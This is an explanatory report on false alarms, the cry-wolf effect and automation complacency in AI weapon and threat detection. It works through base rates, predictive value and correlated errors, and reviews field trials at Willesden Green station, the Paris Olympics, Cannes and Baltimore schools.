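# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and automation complacency in AI surveillance

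## What are the cry-wolf effect and automation complacency?

AI surveillance systems examine camera footage, X-ray images of bags or doorway scanner readings for signs of a threat, such as a gun or a knife, and alert a person when they find one. After seeing many false alerts, that person may respond slowly to new ones or ignore them, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Automation complacency occurs when people check the system's work too little because they expect it to be right.

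### The path of an alert

An alert starts with an image, such as camera footage of a corridor or an X-ray of a bag. Software scores how closely the image, or an object in it, resembles a threat. Someone, usually the system's designer, has already chosen the threshold, which is the score that triggers an alert. When the score reaches the threshold, a box appears around the object on a screen or a tone sounds, and a guard or screener looks at the picture. They then either act, for instance by stopping the person or opening the bag, or close the alert.

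Alarms in cockpits and industrial control rooms work in much the same way. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes the simplest kind as a device that gives a signal only when a measurement leaves a set range. No such device is perfectly reliable, because sensors have technical limits and their data are noisy. The human operator usually has final responsibility for safety, and so has to decide how much to trust each signal.

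For any one person or bag there are four possible outcomes:

| | The system raises an alert | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A threat is present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat is present** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

These names come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines tell a signal from background noise. The table yields two measures of a detector. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Readers often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false, but the two can differ greatly. If almost every bag is harmless, a detector that flags only one harmless bag in a hundred can still raise alerts that are nearly all false.

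A detector with a low threshold catches more weapons but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more weapons through. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the designer typically chooses the threshold, and that the best setting depends on how likely a threat is and how serious each kind of error is. Changing the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and misses. That requires a detector that is better at separating threats from harmless things, an ability that signal detection theory calls sensitivity and writes as d′ ("d-prime").

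### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who falsely shouts "wolf" so often that the villagers stay at home when a wolf really comes. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz turned the idea into a research programme. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he called it the false alarm effect and treated it as a problem of credibility, because people find a warning harder to believe if the threat predicted by the last one did not occur.

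Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect by threatening volunteers with a shock. In the basic procedure, three warnings led up to the threatened shock, and volunteers had three minutes in which they could protect themselves. A false alarm in this set-up is a warning that is not followed by a shock. Breznitz looked for the effect in both the volunteers' fear and their protective behaviour, and designed a further experiment to separate the two.

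Later writers are similarly divided: some define the cry-wolf effect as distrust of the warning system, and others define it by what people do. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) defines it as controllers failing to respond to true alerts and responding late to all alerts. The behavioural definition is more useful for surveillance, since a guard may distrust a detector and still look carefully at every alert because the job requires it. From here on, "cry-wolf effect" means a reduced or slower response to alerts after many false ones.

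The cry-wolf effect begins when a guard assumes an alert is false because earlier ones were, before looking at the flagged picture. A guard who closes an alert after looking at the picture and seeing an umbrella has done the job properly.

How people respond to an alarm therefore depends a good deal on whether they can check it. A person who hears a remote smoke detector, or a pilot who gets an icing alert, may have only the alarm and past experience of it to go on. When other information is available, Manzey and colleagues explain, the operator can act at once, ignore the alert, or check it first. They suggest that people decide in two steps. People who have found that the alerts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong may act on an alert or ignore it without checking. In the cases between, they look for more evidence, which takes time away from their other tasks. Camera and X-ray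 alerts usually come with the image, so the cry-wolf effect in surveillance is likely to appear more often as a skipped or hurried look than as a refusal to respond.

### Automation complacency

The idea of complacency comes from aviation, where automatic systems took over much of the flying and left pilots to supervise them. According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), complacency appears in accident reports as a cause, and more than half of the leading airline captains in one survey thought it was the leading cause of accidents. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener described it as a low level of suspicion.

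Automation complacency still has no agreed definition. Wang and Pinto cite a working definition with three elements: a person is assigned to monitor an automatic system, the person checks it less often than would be best, and performance visibly suffers. The second element is hard to apply because one has to know how much checking would have been right, and a machine that seldom fails may need little. A missed weapon does not by itself prove that a guard was complacent, because a guard who checked as often as was sensible would also miss one now and then.

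Some researchers would rather avoid the word "complacency". Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that using it passes judgement on operators. They cite Neville Moray, who argued that the problem often lies in the tool's design, not the operator's conduct. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's argument that busy operators may know a tool is unreliable and depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other work.

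Alberdi and colleagues add a mechanism that does not involve excess trust. Dealing with false prompts takes time and mental effort, so an operator may not finish searching the rest of the image. This looks like complacency, although the operator has checked the tool's prompts rather than trusting them. These are good reasons to apply the term carefully, but no other term is as widely understood. Here it means checking a machine's work too little because one expects it to be right, and it implies no blame.

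Defined this way, complacency and the cry-wolf effect are opposite errors. A guard affected by the cry-wolf effect discounts the machine's alerts, while a complacent guard accepts what the machine reports, or a lack of alerts, without checking enough.

Many writers nevertheless use "complacency" for both. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a study of tornado warnings in the southeastern United States, describes forecasters' worry that false alarms will produce a "complacent public". The paper adopts a definition of complacency as a tendency to believe that a threat will not happen, and so to ignore it and not prepare. A resident who is complacent in this sense does not believe the warning system, whereas a complacent pilot believes the automation too readily. From here on, this report uses "complacency" only in the aviation sense and "cry-wolf effect" for disregarding warnings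 because of earlier false ones, whatever term the cited paper uses.

### Compliance and reliance

The same person can suffer from both errors, because they are not opposite ends of a single scale of trust. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, proposed a distinction that explains why. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) introduced it as a possible division of trust in warning systems into two dimensions. Meyer then made it part of a general analysis of how people respond to such systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

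Compliance is acting on a machine's alert. Reliance is taking no action because the machine is silent and one assumes that all is well. Alberdi and colleagues note that someone who does nothing during a silence by coincidence is not relying on the machine. A guard who turns to paperwork because the software would have raised an alert if something were wrong is relying on it in Meyer's sense, but a guard who has dozed off is not.

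Dixon and colleagues set out the theory that different machine errors reduce compliance and reliance. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing. Misses should reduce reliance, because people learn that silence can be wrong and start watching the raw information themselves, at the expense of their other tasks. Researchers have disagreed about whether compliance and reliance are really so separate, which is a question for experiment.

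Suppose a lone guard monitors a railway station with software that checks forty camera feeds for weapons. Over several months the software has flagged umbrellas, phones and a cordless drill, but never a gun, and the guard now closes each alert after barely looking at it. Between alerts the guard writes up the shift log and hardly looks at the live feeds, since there are too many to follow and the software is there to check them. The guard thus shows low compliance and high reliance at the same time. A man with a gun could now get past if the software flags the gun but the guard dismisses the alert, or if the software misses the gun while the guard is writing the log.

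The guard's habits fit what the guard has experienced, though they may look inconsistent. Manzey and colleagues point out that as real threats become rarer, a smaller share of alerts are true and a larger share of silences are correct. In a station where almost nobody carries a weapon, an alert is usually wrong and silence is almost always right. A guard could learn both patterns accurately and still be poorly prepared when someone does bring a weapon.

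People can also comply too much, like a guard who stops everyone the software flags without looking at the picture, or rely too little, like one who studies all forty feeds as though the software were not there and so gains nothing from it. Psychologists who study automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice against better evidence, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues use Meyer's terms to explain both. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, such as searching a harmless passenger because a box appeared on the screen, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission, such as failing to stop an armed passenger because no box appeared. Complacency as defined above can produce either kind of error, though in surveillance omissions are more dangerous.

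### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways in which the use of any kind of automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without properly considering the effects on the people who must work with the result.

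Complacency is a form of misuse and the cry-wolf effect a form of disuse. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, uses "automation disuse" as another name for controllers disregarding alerts after frequent false ones. The labels fit particular habits better than they fit people, because one person can have both habits. The guard in the station underuses the software's alerts, which is disuse, and depends too much on its silence, which is misuse.

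Parasuraman and Riley describe misuse as "overreliance", which covers every kind of excessive dependence, including blind obedience to alerts. Meyer uses "reliance" only for how people respond when the machine is silent. From here on, "reliance" has Meyer's narrower meaning, and "dependence" is the general word.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse. They trace many of these alarms to how designers trade false alarms against misses when designing the system. Designers often make this choice without considering the base rate, which is how common the real threat is among everything the system examines.

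## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

Most alerts are false mainly because harmless bags vastly outnumber real threats. Designers add to the false alerts by setting the threshold low, because a missed bomb is so much worse than a needless search.

### Overlapping scores

Detectors make mistakes because some harmless objects score higher than some threats. The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) illustrates this overlap with a hypothetical explosives detector. Readings average 10 for harmless items and 15 for explosives. Each group's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds fall within 1.5 units of the group's average. A reading of 13 could therefore come from either group.

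The report considers thresholds of 10, 12 and 14, and the bell curves give these results:

| Threshold | Hit rate (explosives flagged) | False-alarm rate (harmless items flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 12 | 98% | 9% |
| 14 | 75% | 0.4% |

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3. It is the same in all three rows because moving the threshold doesn't move the curves. To raise sensitivity, engineers have to measure a property that differs more between explosives and harmless items, or make the readings less noisy, for example by observing each item for longer.

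Airport scanners separate the two groups less well. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes two settings for a scanner that looks for explosives in cabin bags. One has a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, similar to multi-view X-ray machines in use at the time. The other has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, both settings have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are equivalent to one scanner with two different thresholds, the first lower than the second. This section uses both settings as worked examples, and a later section describes CASRA's experiment using them with airport screeners.

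### Why designers set the threshold low

If missing a bomb is a million times as bad as searching a harmless bag, it is worth searching any bag with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of holding a bomb. Nearly all of these worthwhile searches will find nothing.

A National Academies committee that studied checked-baggage scanners at US airports found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport screening, also puts a high priority on detection and so has to deal with many false alarms. The TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false-alarm rate costs the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

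The number of false alarms also depends on how small a bomb the scanner is set to detect. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that the official minimum amount of explosive for one early baggage scanner was well above the amount needed to destroy a modern airliner. Operators could lower the threshold to catch smaller bombs, but the scanner would then flag more harmless bags.

A low alert threshold may suit a machine working alone but not one working with a person. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that the pair may do better than the person alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Designers do not always allow for the cry-wolf effect, which can undo some of the benefit of a low threshold.

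### How to work out the share of true alerts

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *p*:

**PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))**

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are threats and raise an alert. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but still raise one, so it covers every alert. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

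If 100 of 10,000 bags (1%) contain explosives, the scanner flags 86 of them at the low threshold. It also flags 20% of the 9,900 harmless bags, or 1,980, so only 86 of the 2,066 alerts are true, about 4%. The high threshold gives 60 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about 11% are true, but the scanner misses 40 bags with explosives, compared with 14 at the low threshold.

| Base rate | Alerts that are true, low threshold (h = 86%, f = 20%) | Alerts that are true, high threshold (h = 60%, f = 5%) |
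|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 92% |
| 9% | 30% | 54% |
| 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 7.4 per million | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

CASRA reports positive predictive values (PPVs) of .3 and .5 for the two settings in its experiment, which corresponds to a base rate of around 9%. At real checkpoints, about 1–2% of X-ray images show explosives. Even that figure is artificially high because airports project stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, and undercover testers carry dummy bombs, to keep screeners in practice.

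The last row of the table is based on the 6,678 firearms that the TSA (2025) intercepted at US checkpoints in 2024 while screening 904 million passengers, or 7.4 firearms per million passengers. This figure excludes any guns that screeners missed, and it is a poor guide to the rate of attacks, which are much rarer than guns in luggage. The row applies the explosives scanner's settings to guns only to illustrate how small the PPV becomes.

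The numbers are more extreme for bombs. The TSA (2025) reported screening over 2 billion carry-on items in 2024. Suppose exactly one had held a bomb. A scanner with the low threshold would have had an 86% chance of flagging it, but would also have flagged about 400 million harmless items. The high threshold would have cut the false alerts to about 100 million and the chance of catching the bomb to 60%. A screener who dealt with 500 alerts every working day for forty years would see about 4 million alerts, almost certainly all false.

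An alert that is probably false can still provide useful information. The odds that a flagged bag holds a threat are the original odds multiplied by *h*/*f*. At the low threshold, that ratio is 86 ÷ 20, or 4.3, so if bombs are rare, a flagged bag is roughly four times as likely to hold one as a bag picked at random. At the high threshold, the ratio is 12. Neither ratio is nearly large enough to make a one-in-a-million threat probable.

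Reducing false alarms would improve the low-threshold scanner's PPV more than catching more bombs would. If the scanner caught every bomb, its PPV at a base rate of 1% would rise only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Halving its false-alarm rate to 10% would nearly double the PPV, to 8%. For half of all alerts to be true at the base rate for guns, the scanner could flag only about six harmless passengers in a million.

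Collision-warning systems in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of crashes that were not about to happen.

### Why accuracy and test results mislead

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right, including harmless cases that raise no alert. At a base rate of 1%, the low-threshold scanner is right about 80% of the time and the high-threshold scanner about 95%. A scanner that is switched off is right 99% of the time, because it never raises an alert and 99% of bags are harmless. When threats are rare, accuracy therefore favors scanners that raise few alerts, even one that finds no threats.

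Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. The National Research Council considers a detector that flags 99% of explosives and clears 99% of harmless items. If half the items in a test contain explosives, 99% of its alerts are true. If 1% of items contain explosives, half of its alerts are true, and if one in 10,000 does, only about 1% are. If the detector screened 500,000 people at a sporting event, it would falsely flag about 5,000 of them.

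The council adds that the public may tolerate alarms that are mostly false. Most alarms from airport metal detectors have nothing to do with weapons, and passengers accept them because people carry metal for many innocent reasons.

Testers need plenty of threats to measure a hit rate, so they include far more than a guard would ever meet. The share of true alerts in such a test depends on how many threats the testers included, so it is a poor guide to the share in the field. To predict the share in the field, a buyer has to combine the test's hit rate and false-alarm rate with a separate estimate of the base rate. With both rates unchanged, the low-threshold scanner would go from 81% true alerts in a test where half the bags held explosives to 4% at a base rate of 1%.

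The National Academies committee noted that scanners' false-alarm rates could be substantially higher at airports than in certification tests. Software may merge several harmless items into one suspicious object, or mistake a harmless item for an explosive with similar properties. Other bags go straight to inspection because they lie badly in the machine or contain something that X-rays cannot penetrate. The National Academies' *Opportunities for Data Fusion* assumed, based on field tests, that 30% of checked bags raise an alert. If the low-threshold scanner's false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 30%, its PPV at a base rate of 1% would fall from 4% to under 3%.

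The typical size of the gap between tests and use is hard to estimate. The committee found that the machines at US airports could record data on false alarms and their causes, but that nobody collected or analysed the data comprehensively.

### Screening in tiers

Shelley Cazares of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, wrote *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2015) for officials who manage the development of threat detectors. The paper explains why developers and operators can disagree about the same detector. Developers look at the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while operators care more about what share of alerts are true and how often there is no threat when the detector gives no alert.

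Cazares describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer sees a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which looks excellent. The operator finds that only 15% of alerts are true, although 99.9% of the items the scanner doesn't flag are harmless.

Cazares thinks officials can still use such a scanner to decide which items should go through a slower, more expensive machine. Items that the cheap scanner clears go straight onto the aircraft, and the expensive machine examines only the 590 that the first one flagged. In the example, the second machine flags 88 of the 90 items with explosives and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. As a result, 78% of the final alerts are true, and the two machines together catch 88% of the explosives.

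Cazares describes the expensive machine as having a lower false-alarm rate than the cheap one, but the counts work out to 5% for both. Most of the improvement comes from the higher base rate, since explosives are in 1% of the cargo that reaches the cheap scanner and 15% of the cargo that reaches the expensive one. If the two machines' mistakes are unrelated, a second machine no better than the cheap scanner would do nearly as well, with 81 true alerts and 25 false ones, or 76% true.

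Tiers also miss more threats, because an item has to raise an alert at every stage to reach a final search. *Opportunities for Data Fusion* gives the example of staff swabbing a flagged bag for traces of explosive. If a bomb has left no residue on the outside, a clean swab would clear a bag that the scanner had rightly flagged. A person checking the flagged image could also wrongly clear the bag. A later section discusses human review as a remedy for false alarms.

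### When both tiers make the same mistakes

The gain from tiers shrinks if the things that fool one machine also fool the other. Suppose an airport puts every bag that the low-threshold scanner flags through another scanner with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, a harmless bag has a 20% × 20% = 4% chance of raising both alerts. If their mistakes are related, the chance is:

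**f² + r f(1 − f)**

Here *r* is the correlation between the two scanners' responses to harmless bags. It is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if the scanners always agree. Replacing *f* with *h* gives the chance that both scanners flag a real threat. For 10,000 bags, 100 of them with explosives, and the same correlation for both kinds of bag, the results are:

| Correlation | Threats flagged twice | Harmless bags flagged twice | Final alerts that are true |
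|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 396 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 1,188 | 6% |
| 1 | 86 | 1,980 | 4% |

If the two scans make mistakes independently, the second scan raises the share of true alerts from 4% to 16%. A correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes removes most of that gain, although both scans then flag a few more of the real threats. If the mistakes are perfectly correlated, the second scan only repeats the first one's results, and the share stays at 4%.

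Data from medical tests show that a correlation of about 0.5 between repeated errors is realistic. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the errors had been unrelated, about 13 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results among patients without cancer was 0.48.

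Plans for repeated baggage scans can therefore overstate the benefit. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013) calculates that if a scanner with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate examined each bag five times, and staff searched only bags flagged at least three times, the hit rate would rise to 99% and the false-alarm rate would fall to 6%. Both rates improve because five scans collect more evidence than one.

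The calculation assumes that the scans are independent because bumps on the conveyor belt would shift the bag between them. Shifting the bag may prevent another false alarm if the first was caused by the bag's position or by overlapping items in the image. It is unlikely to help if the bag contains a harmless material as dense as an explosive, because the material's density will be the same on every scan.

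Using a different AI model for the second check does not guarantee independence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models from a set of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Both papers studied language models, so the figures may not apply to weapon detectors, but they are a good reason to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap before relying on one to check the other.

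Having the tiers measure different things is more promising. The National Research Council concluded that a system combining largely independent ways of detecting explosives is better than a single sensor, though harder to build. For checked bags, *Opportunities for Data Fusion* suggests following an X-ray scan with nuclear quadrupole resonance, which uses radio waves to detect a response from the atomic nuclei in certain explosives. A harmless material as dense as an explosive may not respond to radio waves in the same way.

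### What does a "false-alarm rate" measure?

The low-threshold scanner has a false-alarm rate of 20%, which means it flags one in five harmless bags. At a base rate of 1%, 96% of the alerts a screener sees are false.

Even specialists mix up the terms. Cazares found that defence and security documents sometimes use the same names for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true and the number of false alarms per hour or per mile. The National Academies committee found that baggage-scanner specialists also use the terms inconsistently. In its own report, "false alarm rate" means false alarms as a share of all bags scanned. When threats are rare, this is almost the same as the share of harmless bags flagged.

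News reports can leave unclear whether a false alarm rate is a share of harmless people or a share of alerts. Defense Daily's *ATR Capability for Body Imagers Still High on False Alarms* quotes a TSA official as saying that automated body scanners at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport were producing "between 70 and 80 percent false alarms". This could mean that the scanners flagged 70–80% of harmless passengers, and therefore most people who walked through. It could also mean that 70–80% of alerts were false, so at least one in five was true, which would be remarkably good for a machine detecting something so rare.

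A buyer may also misread a sales claim of a 5% false-alarm rate as meaning that 95% of the scanner's alerts are true. At a base rate of 1%, only 11% of the high-threshold scanner's alerts are true.

The false-alarm rate is also harder to define for camera systems, because video does not come divided into separate items. Cazares explains the problem with a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs. An evaluator can count its false alarms but not the places where it is correctly silent, because the road could be divided into ten-metre or one-centimetre sections. Shorter sections make the false-alarm rate appear lower.

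If software checks each of forty video feeds once a second, it makes about 3.5 million checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks would give the guard about 35 false alerts a day. If the software checked ten times a second and still raised 35 false alerts a day, its false-alarm rate would be ten times lower, but the guard would get just as many false alerts. Cazares recommends counting false alarms per hour, or per unit of distance or area, for detectors that watch a continuous stream.

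## How many false alerts do AI surveillance systems raise in use?

Where operators have published counts, AI surveillance systems have raised from a few hundred to tens of thousands of alerts, and usually fewer than one in a hundred led anyone to step in. The share of false alerts is harder to state because operators define "false" differently. On the Paris metro during the 2024 Olympics, a quarter of the alerts were false if only the software's mistakes count, but 99% were false if correct alerts about things that didn't matter are included.

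### A year at Willesden Green station

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested AI software on the cameras at Willesden Green station in north-west London from October 2022 to September 2023. The software looked for people on the tracks, people lingering near the platform edge, wheelchairs, weapons, litter and several other things that TfL had chosen with the station's staff. It raised over 44,000 alerts, according to TfL's *Smart Stations*, a review by the team that ran the trial.

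Over 19,000 of those alerts went to the station's supervisors as the events happened, an average of 55 a day. Each appeared on a tablet in the office, and the supervisor could open the picture and mark the alert "Valid (Action Required)", "Valid (No Action Required)" or "Invalid". An alert about a member of staff in a restricted area, for example, was valid but needed no action.

The software logged the other 25,000 or so alerts for later analysis without sending them to supervisors. Most were about fare dodging. TfL and the unions had agreed to keep those alerts from station staff because of concerns about violence at work.

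Supervisors marked 1% of alerts at Willesden Green as invalid. Some websites state that nearly half were false, but TfL's review contains no such finding. The figure may come from a misreading of the 19,000 live alerts, which make up 43% of the total. "Live" only means that staff received the alerts at the time.

The software's real share of mistakes was probably higher than that. Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the live alerts, so nobody recorded a verdict on the rest. TfL also reports many false alerts about e-scooters and unfolded bicycles, partly because the software could not distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters. The software raised 644 such alerts before TfL switched them off. If even a third of those were mistakes, they alone would exceed 1% of all live alerts.

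Correct alerts caused trouble too. The litter detector found newspapers and paper cups so accurately that it frustrated staff, and TfL disabled it. At one platform gate the software correctly flagged the driver every time a train terminated, so TfL stopped monitoring that gate. Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to turn off every alert except the one for people on the track, since they already knew who was in the station.

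The weapon detector raised six alerts. They probably came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete through the closed station, because TfL's totals include tests and TfL had no reports of weapon alerts outside them. Innocent passengers seem to have set off the detector very rarely, if at all. The trial gives no hit rate for weapons, so the detector may have raised few alerts because it was accurate or because it was insensitive.

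Supervisors acknowledged fewer alerts in the later months of the trial. Some responded hours or days late, and TfL eventually set the software to close any alert still open after an hour. Supervisors acknowledged 63% of alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour, most of which concerned bicycles and scooters, but only 36% of alerts about passengers who might be at risk, such as people standing over the yellow line at the platform edge.

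The cry-wolf effect or the way TfL ran the trial could explain the decline. Under the agreement with the unions, using the software was voluntary. Some supervisors used it on every shift, others seldom worked at the station and forgot their login details, and a small group did not want to use it. Supervisors could also see an alert on the tablet and tell passengers over the loudspeaker to stand back without acknowledging the alert. TfL noticed a large increase in these announcements and linked over 300 alerts to an announcement. The review recommends making the software an essential part of supervisors' equipment to improve the response rate.

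### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of AI on live camera footage at large events and on the transport serving them. Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The software could look for eight kinds of event, including intrusions into closed areas, abandoned objects, overcrowding, fires and weapons. The law also set up an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), which reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Each organisation compiled its own counts using its own criteria, so the committee advises caution with the figures.

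The RATP's counts for the Olympics show how much the results depended on what the software was looking for:

| Type of alert | Alerts | Mistakes by the software | Alerts that mattered to security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Overcrowding | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |

The SNCF found a similar pattern in 1,552 alerts over 56 days. About a quarter of its intrusion alerts and two thirds of its abandoned-object alerts were false. The software mistook benches, signs, puddles, reflections and sometimes people sitting still for abandoned bags. Many false intrusion alerts arose because a camera image is flat, so a passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the track if the track is behind their head and shoulders.

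Overcrowding alerts did better partly because the operators set high thresholds. One setting triggered an alert only when more than ten people were packed together at over five per square metre. The RATP set the speed threshold for its crowd-movement alerts so high that the software raised none during the Olympics. High thresholds spared staff many false alerts, but it is unknown how many events the software missed as a result.

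During the 2024 Cannes film festival, the city's surveillance software raised 37,194 alerts. Police officers dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. Nearly a third went unhandled. One officer at a time handled the alerts, day and night. If the software ran for all twelve days of the festival, the officer on duty dealt with an alert every 40 seconds on average. An officer with that workload would have to skip some alerts even if they trusted every one.

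Cannes was also the only place to test weapon detection. At the festival, the software mistook outstretched arms and people scratching their noses for guns. It also missed some guns that police officers carried, especially those held close to the body. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen lower cameras and worked with the supplier on better settings, including a higher alert threshold. The software then recognised the weapons of soldiers on patrol but still flagged bag straps and pushchairs. In all its trials, Cannes sent officers to check only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that someone had won at the funfair.

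Few alerts led to an intervention elsewhere either. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai*, a Senate report on the trial, count seven interventions by the SNCF, mostly for intrusions, and one by the Paris police. The RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room, and staff intervened in a few of them. Interventions were rare partly because security at the Games was extraordinarily heavy. About 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region on an average day, and they noticed most problems without help from the cameras. The one police intervention was at Vaires-sur-Marne, where a large, uninhabited island near the venue had no permanent patrol.

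Most of the staff the Comité d'évaluation met liked the software, but some officers in Paris and Cannes had felt discouraged during early tests by the number of alerts, most of which were irrelevant. One Paris officer said the technology was perhaps the future, but not the present. Opinions improved as the officers learned to use the software and adjusted its settings. At the SNCF, one video operator did not mind the false alerts because the reason for them was always clear, and five of the six operators surveyed wanted the trials to continue. Staff gave these opinions to evaluators or their own employers, and the committee did not measure whether discouraged officers answered alerts more slowly or checked them less carefully.

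Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the cameras or abandoning them, and recommended a longer trial. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports that Parliament has since extended the trial to the end of 2030 and opened it to some buildings that are particularly at risk. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that during the debate on that extension, de La Gontrie told the Senate that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons, while the interior minister called it indispensable.

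### Evolv scanners in Baltimore's city schools

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that are supposed to tell weapons from everyday metal objects such as keys. Six Baltimore high schools tried them before the school district bought its own. According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*, the scanners made over 73,000 scans, raised over 17,500 alerts and found ten weapons. The district's spokesman gave the share of true alerts as 1%, but ten in 17,500 is about 0.06%. WMAR, a local television station, reported that Chromebook laptops kept setting off the scanners.

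The district now has 53 scanners in 27 high schools under a four-year, $5.5 million contract. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* describes figures that officials gave the city council at a hearing. In a pilot, about 14,000 people entered through the scanners each morning, and about 30% of entries raised an alert. That is roughly 4,200 alerts each morning, mostly for items such as glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. At that rate, a 180-day school year would bring about 750,000 alerts. The scanners detected no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one by the time of the hearing.

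The same scanners raised far fewer alerts in a trial on the New York subway. ArcaMax reports 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns in 3,000 searches. If each knife set off one alert, about 4% of searches raised an alert and one alert in eleven was true. Students often carry laptops and metal-ringed binders, which probably explains part of the difference. The scanners' sensitivity settings may also have differed. Baltimore's chief operating officer for schools told WMAR that the pilot had shown the district it needed to pay attention to sensitivity levels.

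Schools also reduce false alerts by changing what goes through the scanner. Government Technology reports that students in Baltimore take out laptops, binders, umbrellas and metal glasses cases before they walk through. One student worried that others could hide knives in items the scanner no longer examines. Education Week (2026) found that many districts with the most popular AI detectors report repeated false alarms on spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles. No federal agency tracks the use of these systems, so there is no national count.

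Evolv's marketing had suggested that such alerts would be much less of a problem. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making misleading claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from making unsupported claims of this kind and let some schools cancel their contracts. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case did not establish the scanners' hit rate or false-alarm rate.

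Baltimore had signed its contract before the FTC acted. Mark Conway, the councilman who chaired the hearing, asked whether the city had overpaid for a slightly more sophisticated metal detector. Although the scanners are marketed as able to tell weapons from laptops, they flagged about a quarter of the people who passed through them, according to the pilot's figures, and staff then had to look for the cause by hand.

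### Gun detection on school cameras

Baltimore County's school district, which is separate from Baltimore City's, uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in footage from its existing cameras. The state inspector general counted 9,500 of these cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. Such software can only detect a gun that is in view, whereas a walk-through scanner can detect one in a bag or under a coat.

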